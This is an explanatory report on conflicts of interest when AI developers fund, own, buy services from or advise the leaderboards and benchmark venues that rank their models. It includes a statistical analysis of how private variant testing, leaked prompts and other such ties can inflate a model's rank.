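# Conflicts of interest when AI developers run or fund the venues that rank their models

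## What is a ranking venue, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

A ranking venue is a leaderboard, arena or benchmark platform that ranks AI models by published scores. Most of these are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build the models, called developers, compete for the top places and advertise the ones they win. Many developers also give the venues money, buy their services, or see test material and results that the public does not.

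Stock markets faced a similar problem long before AI leaderboards did. On the New York Stock Exchange, the firm that ran the auction for a stock could also trade that stock for itself, and some operators of private trading venues had sister companies that traded on them. Regulators responded with rules on separation, disclosure and audit. Whether such rules would suit AI leaderboards depends on how alike the two cases are, and comparing them requires some definitions.

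### Three kinds of ranking venue

The oldest kind of ranking venue gives every model the same fixed questions and counts the correct answers. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, call these static benchmark leaderboards. One of their examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans dozens of academic subjects. A fixed test is easy to repeat, and two people who run it the same way should get about the same score. Its weakness is that the questions can leak into training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the questions, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. Some test owners therefore keep their questions secret, which protects the test but also makes an early look at the questions valuable.

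LMSYS, a research group with members at the University of California, Berkeley, gave leakage as its reason for starting a live vote instead. Its leaderboard opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena and run by its own company. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, then votes for the better one or declares a tie. The names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also compare named models, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. New questions arrive all the time, so no developer can memorise the test. But the score measures what visitors like, which may differ from what is correct.

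A third kind of venue is the composite index, in which an operator runs many tests and combines the results into one number. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Weights vary within a category. HLE-Diamond, a fixed set of 1,000 hard questions, counts for 10% of the index, while a test built on long office projects counts for 15%. There is no neutral way to set these weights, and a model that is strong at coding would rank higher if coding counted for more. Models from three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge the office test, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own family of models.

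### How votes become a rating

Arena rates AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most probable. Percentages of wins alone would not be a fair comparison, because models face different opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

The gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model to the other. Equal ratings mean even odds. By the formula in *Foundation Model Engineering*, a model rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time. The gaps at the top are far smaller. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that the two leading models on Arena's text leaderboard, both from Google, scored 1,539 and 1,528 on 24 November 2026. By the same formula, the leader should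 win about 52% of the votes between them.

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but most models stay the same after release. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives this as its reason for switching to Bradley–Terry, under which the order of the votes doesn't matter and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Because Bradley–Terry assumes that a model does not change, LMSYS also had to separate two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had shared one entry. Their ratings differed by 49 points, which suggests that one name on a leaderboard can cover models that perform quite differently, though LMSYS could not rule out that a change in Arena's users explained part of the gap.

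A rating from a sample of votes is an estimate, and fewer votes make it less certain. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it publishes a range around each score. It also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' ranges. A worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the venue's open-source ranking code, shows how wide the spread can be. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed second, with a score of 1,098 and a range from 1,082 to 1,114. Four of the models below it have ranges that overlap with that one, so its true place could be anywhere from second to sixth, even counting only the ten models shown.

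### Who relies on rankings

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chief information officers, reports that companies buying AI increasingly refer to outside benchmarks such as LMArena as a first filter, then run their own trials and ask employees what they think. A commentary in Fortune (2025) warned businesses not to rely on leaderboards alone, since they seldom test the work that a particular company needs done.

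Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about leaderboards. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and others they trusted. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The sample is tiny and came largely through one Canadian university, but it suggests that not everyone simply picks the top-ranked model. Rankings may still influence these people's choices indirectly, through colleagues who consult them.

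Technology writers use the scores as shorthand. When the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described a new Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, he led with its 52 points on the Artificial Analysis index and named a much larger model that scored just one point higher. The scores' influence on investors in AI companies is harder to document, although investors see the same numbers in the same announcements. Developers behave as if rankings matter. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important lever for marketing because customers use them to choose.

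### A risk to judgement

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the survey of chief information officers thirteen days after announcing its investment in LMArena (Midha, 2025, *Investing in LMArena*). The survey reported that buyers were using LMArena, which the firm partly owned. The finding may well be accurate, but the firm had a conflict of interest when it published the survey.

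Medicine has defined conflicts of interest carefully because drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers whose judgement patients depend on. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or a career, will unduly influence how someone serves a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. For a ranking venue, the primary interest is a ranking that reflects how well the models perform. Secondary interests include a sponsor's goodwill, a customer's next contract, and the success of a model in which the operator has a share.

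Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, means that the scores actually favour someone, and showing it takes evidence about the scores. Fraud also requires intent to deceive. For example, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. Those facts establish a conflict of interest, but not that the FrontierMath score OpenAI announced was too high. By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". That is an allegation of actual distortion, and it would be serious even if Meta had no tie to any venue.

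Conflict-of-interest rules apply to people's situation rather than their motives because motives are hard to establish. Running a venue involves many small choices. Arena's staff, for example, decide when a rating has settled, how often to show a new model to voters, and when to retire an old one. Each choice can have a respectable reason, and an outsider who examined one would learn little about why the staff made it. The National Academies add that a full inquiry into motives would be slow and intrusive, and that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. A rule that required proof of bias would therefore seldom apply in time. Focusing on the situation also protects the people involved, because saying that an operator has a conflict describes its position without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

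A conflict of interest doesn't always justify ending the tie that creates it. Industry money pays for useful medical research and has paid for useful benchmarks. The National Academies ask how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the conflicted person has more discretion. By that standard, a single gift of computing credits should worry readers of a leaderboard less than a customer who supplies a large part of the venue's income every year. The harm depends on how many people rely on the judgement and whether anyone independent reviews it.

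The ties between developers and ranking venues take six main forms, and one relationship can combine several:

- ownership: a developer holds a stake in the company behind the venue, or owns it outright;
- operation: a developer writes or runs the test itself. Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, created FrontierCode 2.0, and a version of that test appears in the Artificial Analysis index, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. An index can thus include a tie that its own operator does not have;
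- funding: a developer gives money or free computing. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the leaderboard to researchers, lists Google and Microsoft among the project's supporters. LMSYS stated that year that all its funding came as gifts with "no strings attached";
- custom: a developer pays the venue for a service. Arena now earns its living by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories that build models;
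- privileged access: a developer sees questions, data or results before others do, or instead of them. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the venue's policy of April 2026, developers may test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and receive the results and users' conversations privately;
- people or investors in common: the same person works for both sides, or the same fund owns part of both. Andreessen Horowitz, the investor in LMArena, also holds a stake in OpenAI, as The Decoder notes.

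### The comparison with stock markets

A stock exchange is a regulated marketplace where buyers and sellers of shares meet and everyone can see the prices on offer. In the United States an exchange is also a self-regulatory organisation, which means the law requires it to police its own members. A specialist was the firm that ran the auction for a given stock on the exchange floor. CNN Money's *The role of specialists at the NYSE* (2001) says brokers left orders with the specialist to carry out once the price reached a certain level. The specialist could also trade the stock for its own account, but according to the SEC, the US markets regulator, exchange rules barred it from trading ahead of investors at the same price.

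A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display orders. The name sounds sinister, but the 

*Dark Pools in Equity Trading* (2014) traces the name "dark pool" to the venues' practice of not displaying orders, which attracted pension funds and other large investors. US law treats dark pools as a type of alternative trading system, and FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* notes that each one must be operated by a broker-dealer, a firm in the business of trading securities. The operator may therefore have trading interests of its own, or have an affiliate (a company under common ownership or control with it) that does.

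Finance has tried three kinds of remedy for conflicts of interest: separation, disclosure and audit. Separation removes a tie or limits its influence. For example, a rule may forbid an operator to trade on its own venue, or keep its traders away from customers' data. Disclosure leaves the tie in place but lets people discount what they read or use another venue. Audit gives someone without the tie the power to check what the operator did. The National Academies consider disclosure usually necessary but often insufficient, and they insist that reviewers have no conflicts of their own.

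The case for borrowing from finance is that the operator of a ranking venue is in a similar position to a specialist, who knew about orders that other traders could not see and had some discretion over how the auction ran. The operator may know unreleased models' scores or hold secret questions, and it decides how to test and what to publish. In both settings, outsiders rely on a process they can only partly observe, while the operator, or someone close to it, can gain from the outcome.

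The most obvious difference from trading is that a ranking affects money only indirectly, by changing opinions. If an investor gets a worse price because a specialist traded ahead of them, a regulator can calculate the loss from the trading records. A company that buys the wrong model because of a flattering score may never find out. If it does, it will struggle to separate the ranking's influence from that of its own trials, the price and the salesperson. That makes it harder to identify victims, set penalties or tell whether a rule has worked.

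Some people now bet on the rankings, however, and for them a change in first place moves money at once. On Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where traders buy contracts on future events, some contracts pay out according to which model or company leads Arena's text leaderboard on a set day. DeFi Rate puts Polymarket's volume on this question at $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026. Anyone who had seen a strong unreleased model's private score could, in principle, trade on it before the public knew.

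## Which AI developers own, fund or pay the venues that rank them?

Google owns a ranking venue, and Meta has bought almost half of a company that runs another. The most common tie is that developers buy private tests from the companies that publicly rank their models. Arena has the largest known business selling such tests.

### Arena's customers and income

In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, began selling its AI Evaluations service to model developers and other businesses that use AI. Buyers get an analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, a sample of the underlying feedback, and an agreed delivery date. Developers can use the service to test a model on real questions before releasing it, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. These paid tests run on the same platform as the public leaderboard.

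Around the turn of the year, Arena's annualised revenue was $30 million, or about $2.5 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that it had reached $100 million by June, or more than $8 million a month. Neither figure is a full year's income. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the revenue depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically like a subscription. A large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly.

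It is unclear how much of this money comes from developers. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in Arena, wrote that the world's leading model developers use the service and that demand comes from both developers and other businesses. Arena's launch announcement does not name customers or give prices. Arena could withstand losing any one developer if developers together supply a tenth of the revenue, but if a few supply most of it, each has considerable bargaining power.

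Arena says developers cannot buy a place on its leaderboard. When it launched the service, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". In an interview, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, described the public leaderboard as a charity. He said developers cannot pay to add or remove a model, and that the scores reflect users' votes.

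No public evidence shows that Arena has sold a place or a score. But Arena's promise does not cover how customers use the information they buy. A developer that learns which answers Arena's voters prefer could use that to raise its next model's score without anyone at Arena breaking a rule.

Arena also pays the companies that supply its models for the computing behind every answer its visitors see. In Latent Space's interview, Angelopoulos said that these companies give Arena only the standard discounts that any large customer would get. In 2024, by contrast, the project relied on gifts. Some of the developers that Arena ranks are now also its suppliers and customers.

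### Artificial Analysis and Design Arena

Artificial Analysis has a similar business on a smaller scale. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, described it in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), when the company had just over 20 staff. Some of its income comes from businesses that subscribe to its reports, such as a guide to choosing between renting chips and paying another company to run a model. The rest comes from private tests, some for companies that build AI. Hill-Smith said no one pays to be on the public website.

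Developers sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model for testing, and could in principle supply a better version than the one they sell. The founders said Artificial Analysis guards against this by also testing the public version through accounts that do not carry its name. Hill-Smith said no developer had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors cannot cheat.

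This is a good reason to doubt that a venue would favour one developer. If OpenAI suspected that Google had bought a better score, it would have the motive and the expertise to complain. The argument is weaker where paying customers share an interest. They might all prefer a test that suits large commercial models, and the small research groups that lose out would have less influence.

Artificial Analysis lists the interviewer, Shawn Wang, among its backers, so he has a stake in the company's success. The founders' account is useful because they know their own business, but it is not independent evidence.

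Design Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on the designs they produce, appears to depend more heavily on developers. According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, its main paying customers are the developers whose products it ranks. They can buy data and a view of how their models are performing. Sacra also mentions paid onboarding of models but does not explain what the payment covers. This would go further than anything Arena or Artificial Analysis says it sells. Design Arena says it uses random match-ups, hidden model names, published settings and a "preliminary" label on scores with few votes. These safeguards make it harder to favour a model during voting, but they do not change who its main customers are.

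The evidence on Design Arena is more limited because it comes from an analyst's short summary, whereas Arena and Artificial Analysis have publicly described their own customers.

### Investors and backers

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital and Endeavor Catalyst also invested, as did five existing investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, AMP PBC, QuantumLight and The House Fund. Arena had raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. LMArena said Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the January round, and that Kleiner Perkins and Laude Ventures were among the other participants.

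OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on these lists, but some of their investors are. Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Andreessen Horowitz holds a stake in OpenAI and invested in Arena. Its partner Anjney Midha also found the researchers at Berkeley, arranged grants, set up a legal entity for them and served as the company's first chief executive. Angelopoulos said Midha left the founders free to walk away if they decided against starting a business.

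A fund that owns part of both a developer and Arena gains if the developer's models rank highly, but its share of Arena would lose value if buyers stopped trusting the rankings. The funds also back rival developers, so they would disagree about which to favour. Shared investors therefore seem to put less pressure on Arena than paying customers, who deal with its staff directly and can pay another company instead.

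Artificial Analysis' backers are individuals, several of whom have held posts at developers. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Andrew Ng joined Amazon's board in 2024, and Charlie Songhurst joined Meta's in 2025. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who gave Artificial Analysis early funding through their AI Grant programme, went to work on AI at Meta in 2025. A venue can thus acquire a tie to a developer simply because an investor changes jobs. Artificial Analysis names its backers on its website, but does not list their other posts or the size of their stakes.

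### Developers that own venues or write tests

Google bought Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, in 2017. Kaggle now hosts benchmarks and leaderboards for AI models, including Google's. In August 2025 it opened Game Arena, where models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third. One tournament cannot show that a venue is fair, but the host of a chess tournament has little room to favour any model because the rules decide who wins.

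ARC Prize, a non-profit known for its abstract puzzle tests, has also run its public competitions on Kaggle. A benchmark can therefore depend on a platform that a developer owns, even when the developer did not write the questions.

Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data and publishes leaderboards based partly on secret questions. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale had also helped to create Humanity's Last Exam. HLE-Diamond, which is drawn from that test, counts towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks Meta's models.

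Developers also publish their own benchmarks. OpenAI created GDPval, which tests models on office work such as spreadsheets and slides. Latent Space's interview describes how Artificial Analysis built its own version of GDPval, which it planned at the time of the interview to add to its main index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that by version 5.0.1 of the index, the company was running the test separately, alongside OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenAI had a conflict of interest when it designed and scored GDPval, but its first results, published in September 2025, put a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in first place.

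Specialised indices have similar ties. One of the six tests in the Artificial Analysis Decision Index comes from NVIDIA, which makes chips and also builds models. NVIDIA and IBM, which also builds models, advised on the scope and methods of a cyber defence index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. Two other partners, Collinear AI and Vercel, contributed tests whose questions stay private. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, is also one of Artificial Analysis' backers. Artificial Analysis announced each partner's role, but readers can't see what advice NVIDIA and IBM gave or whether Artificial Analysis followed it.

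### Donations, credits and membership fees

Non-profit evaluators depend less on sales, but most still receive some support from developers. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created the FrontierMath benchmark with funding from OpenAI.

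MLCommons is a consortium that runs speed tests for AI hardware and a safety benchmark for chatbots. Its members pay fees, and its founding board in 2020 included representatives of Google, Facebook (now Meta), NVIDIA, Intel and Alibaba. Companies whose products MLCommons tests help to govern it, but no single member controls it, and rival companies agree on the rules together.

The table lists the main ties. The last column gives the source, or the organisation that made the tie public.

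| Venue or evaluator | Tie to developers | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Developers buy private evaluations | The service and total annualised revenue | LMArena; Constantin |
| Arena | Some investors have also backed OpenAI or Anthropic | Investors' names | *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* |
| Artificial Analysis | Companies that build AI buy private tests | The types of service and customer | Latent Space |
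| Artificial Analysis | Several backers have held posts at developers | Backers' names | Artificial Analysis |
| Artificial Analysis' cyber index | NVIDIA and IBM advised on scope and methods | Each partner's role | Artificial Analysis |
| Design Arena | Developers are the main paying customers | Voting safeguards | Sacra |
| Kaggle | Google owns it | The ownership | Google |
| Scale AI | Meta agreed to buy 49% in 2025 | The stake and its price | Meta and Scale AI |
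| Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | The funding and OpenAI's access | Epoch AI |
| METR | Developers give free access and credits | The policy on payment | METR |
| MLCommons | Members pay fees and help to govern it | The members' names | MLCommons |

Nearly all of these ties have been announced or described by one of the parties. The main exception is Design Arena's dependence on developers, for which the source is Sacra's analysis. Whether any of these ties has changed a ranking is still disputed.

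### Why developers' money is so common

Testing models has become much more expensive. When Artificial Analysis started, its founders paid for all its tests themselves, which cost hundreds of dollars in total. Models then answered short questions, often without reasoning first, but now a model can take up to 100 steps on a single task in the company's version of GDPval. Results also vary between runs, so Artificial Analysis repeats its tests, at full price each time, until it is 95% confident that the index score is accurate to within about one point.

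A venue could avoid this expense by copying the scores that developers publish, but those scores aren't comparable because developers test their models in different ways. Hill-Smith recalled that Google gave its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model 32 worked examples on each topic in MMLU to produce a score above GPT-4's.

Live voting also costs money to run. Angelopoulos said that Arena was handling tens of millions of conversations a month in late 2025, and that most of the $100 million it had raised went to computing. Newer tests, in which models act as agents, are even more demanding. According to Sacra, Arena recorded over 160,000 of these tasks in one week, with more than 2 million uses of tools such as web search, or at least 12 per task.

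Venues also need developers to provide unreleased models. Felicis says people visit Arena partly because they can try the newest models free, often before general release. Those visitors cast the votes that make up the ranking. A developer could make Arena less attractive to visitors by withholding its unreleased models, so a venue that took no money from developers would still not be fully independent of them.

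Few others have as strong a reason as AI developers to pay the venues that rank models. Once a venue publishes a score, anyone can repeat it, so readers have little reason to buy it. Charging visitors to vote would drive many of them away. A business choosing an AI model may consult a leaderboard only occasionally, and it still has to run its own trials. Developers produce new versions all the time and want to know how each one performs. Before it had a product to sell, Arena identified AI companies as likely customers because evaluations could speed up their work.

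Grants are an alternative, and both METR and Epoch AI have relied heavily on them. Arena's founders considered remaining an academic project or becoming a non-profit, but concluded that neither would bring in enough money. They had a reason to prefer a company, since founders can own shares in one, but they also had computing bills to pay. Ordinary businesses will pay too, as Artificial Analysis' subscribers do, but they are buying advice on how to use AI, and the public rankings remain free.

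## How can a developer's tie to a venue change its rank?

A tie to a ranking venue can raise a developer's rank in six ways. Most depend on something the venue grants, such as private tests or early access to questions. All six can happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

| How the rank changes | Must the venue cooperate? | How it can happen without bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests many private variants and releases the best | Yes: it runs the tests and keeps the results private | Companies normally compare versions before a release |
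| The developer trains on prompts or questions that others cannot see | Usually, but a developer that runs its own model receives Arena users' prompts automatically | Test questions can slip into training data unnoticed |
| The venue shows the developer's models more often, or retires them later | Yes | Visitors like to try the newest and best models |
| The developer influences which tasks count | Yes on a fixed test, no on an open vote | Developers suggest the tasks they know best |
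| The developer controls when and whether results appear | Yes | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| The venue's staff fear losing a customer or early access | Staff may act on this fear without any request from the developer | Staff may not notice that they are being lenient |

### From votes to ratings

The effect of private testing on an Arena score can be worked out from the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. The chance that a voter prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out in a study of Arena led by researchers at the developer Cohere. Arena's scale turns strengths into points, so that a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the strength. If A is rated *a* and B is rated *b*, then:

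chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A rating's standard error measures how far chance typically moves the rating from its true value. With about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error works out to 10 points, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer privately tests N equally good variants and releases the one with the highest rating. Each rating equals the variant's true score plus a random error. The released variant probably rated highest because it happened to draw more favorable voters.

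The expected size of the luck depends on N. Measure the errors in standard errors and assume that they follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, the chance that all N do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error. Averaging x over that density gives:

expected maximum = N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

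Here φ is the density of the bell curve, and the integral runs over all values of x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general version that also covers the second-largest draw, the third-largest and so on. Evaluated by computer, the integral is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

If a developer tests 27 identical variants, the number that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta before its Llama 4 release, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best variant will appear about 20 points too high on average (2.00 × 10). If the venue then starts again with fresh votes, the new errors are independent of the old ones and the expected gain falls to zero. If the venue pools old and new votes, the gain shrinks more slowly, to about 10 points once there are as many new votes as old. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Strategic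 Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers cannot profit from luck in private tests as long as the venue leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

Fresh votes do not solve the problem if a developer enters several copies of a model publicly. Hays and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an extra copy of a competitive model raises its developer's chance of holding first place, because chance affects each copy's score separately. In their simplest example, all developers have equally good models, so with ten developers each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%. It can gain this advantage without a better model or any favour from the venue beyond permission to enter more than once.

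Luck also inflates the top scores on leaderboards that use fixed questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again. They estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025.

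A model can rank higher than it deserves without any tie to the venue or bad intent, because whichever model comes first is likely to have been lucky. Private testing adds to this effect by giving one developer more chances at a lucky score. The luck also lasts longer on a fixed test, because a model that happens to suit those 500 tasks will suit them again next month, and only new questions would reveal that it had been lucky.

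### The part of the gain that lasts

Real variants are seldom identical. A developer may train one to give longer answers and another to write better code, and voters will like some more than others. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points around the developer's average, and measurement error still has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The highest-rated of 27 variants will therefore appear about 36 points above average.

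True differences account for 225 of the 325 units of variance (15² out of 15² + 10²), or 69%. If scores are normally distributed, the same share of the winner's 36-point lead is real on average. About 25 points therefore remain when new votes arrive, and about 11 disappear. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of variants.

| Variants tested | Apparent lead of the best over the average | Real part | Luck |
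|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 points | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 points | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 28 points | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 36 points | 25 | 11 |

The first few variants a developer tests privately bring most of the benefit. Testing ten gives more than three-quarters of the lasting gain from testing 27, so a limit on private tests would have to be low to make much difference.

A 25-point lead gives a win rate of about 53.6%, which few users would notice in conversation. But the leading models are close together. Hays and colleagues noted in early 2026 that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 points. If the twenty models were evenly spaced, 25 points would span about eight places.

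Arena and its critics interpret these 25 points differently. Singh and colleagues describe choosing the best of N variants as a source of upward bias. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that their simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error. Arena argues that the random error disappears as new votes come in, and that the real differences are not a problem because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

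Arena is right that the 25 points are not a measurement error. Voters do prefer the chosen variant, and customers who share their preferences benefit if the developer releases it. The objection is that developers do not have equal chances to test variants and pick the best. If a rival's variants are 20 points better on average, but it can enter only one, chosen without testing, the developer with 27 tries can still expect to finish about 5 points ahead, and new votes will not reverse the order. Customers then see the weaker developer on top and never see the rival's best variant. Equal rules would help, but a small laboratory that can afford to train only one version would still have no other variants to choose from.

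The ranked model may also differ from the released one. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard was customised "to optimize for human preference". Anyone who downloaded the ordinary version did not get the model that had earned the score. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. The policy addresses substitution but does not remove the advantage from searching.

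### Training on what others cannot see

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that visitors send to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's computers may see only a sample. Developers also get the conversations that Arena shares after private tests. Singh and colleagues found that some prompts recur in later months, sometimes word for word, so a developer can use earlier prompts to prepare for the next test. It can train on the prompts themselves, or use them to learn what visitors ask about and then collect more training data on those subjects.

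On a fixed test, a developer that has seen only some of the questions can still gain a lot. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a leaderboard of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU to calculate how many subjects a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training puts its model on top in each of those subjects. If the ranking depends on the plain average score, the median model needs 16 subjects. If it depends on the share of rivals that a model beats in each subject, the median is 44.5. A leak helps less under the second formula because a model can beat each rival only once per subject, however much it improves, while a plain average rewards the full size of the improvement.

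### More exposure and later retirement

Arena's April 2026 policy allowed it to show new and leading models more often, which Arena says improves the experience for visitors. The software gives less weight to votes from pairs that appear too often, so extra exposure should not raise a score directly, but it does give the developer more prompts to learn from. This can help the developers of leading models stay ahead, even if Arena only wants to keep visitors interested.

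Retiring a model has less predictable effects. The model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, so its rating reflects what visitors used to ask. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and 2,000 votes in which the questions gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When they retired one model halfway through, it and one of the other three finished lower than they would have if it had stayed, while the remaining two finished higher. Removing too many models can also split the rest into groups with no opponents in common, which Bradley–Terry cannot reliably compare.

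A venue would find it hard to help a customer by retiring models, because it would have to predict how the remaining ratings would move. Keeping the customer's models in the vote for longer would be simpler, because those models would keep receiving prompts. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired, so outsiders can look for a pattern.

### Influence over the tasks

A developer that helps design a test can steer it towards its own strengths. An evaluator that sells other products can do the same. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses companies such as Scale AI that sell training data and also run leaderboards. If a client's model has learned from a company's data, a test that favours the skills taught by that data makes both the model and the data look good. The company might design such a test in good faith, because its staff would naturally test the skills they thought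 important enough to teach.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers learning which skills a benchmark rewards. Each developer starts with a rough idea of the benchmark's hidden weights and improves it after every round of scores. Scores rise faster than customer satisfaction when the weights differ from what customers need and developers discover that working on the benchmark raises scores faster than working on those needs. A developer that advised on the test would start out knowing the weights that its rivals have to work out.

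In an open vote, visitors choose the prompts, so a model that is unusually good in one language gains if more of the prompts are in that language. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on Arena's public data that changing the mix of prompts, or the set of competing models, can move a model many places. Someone could change the mix of prompts on purpose without any help from the venue. The mix could also change by accident, for example if a newspaper in one country recommends the site to its readers.

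### Control over publication

A developer would gain much less from private testing if every result became public. But Arena's policy lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Nobody can stop the testing of a public model once Arena has started it. By then, the developer has already chosen which variant to release.

A score published at launch, when journalists and customers are paying most attention, can still include the 11 points of luck from the worked example. Arena labels such scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, but journalists may leave that label out of a headline about a new leader.

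Safety evaluators sometimes give developers more formal control over what they publish. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR is not a ranking venue, but a venue that signed a similar agreement might be unable to publish a poor result.

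### Fear of losing a customer or early access

An evaluator may go easy on a developer without being asked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside assessors need developers' cooperation to test future models, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that could end that cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or become close to its staff, and it suggests rotating evaluators. Both works argue from incentives and do not measure how often this happens.

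Developers can also do without any particular evaluator, so one that annoys a customer may lose the work to the customer itself. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 of the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that the developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations internally.

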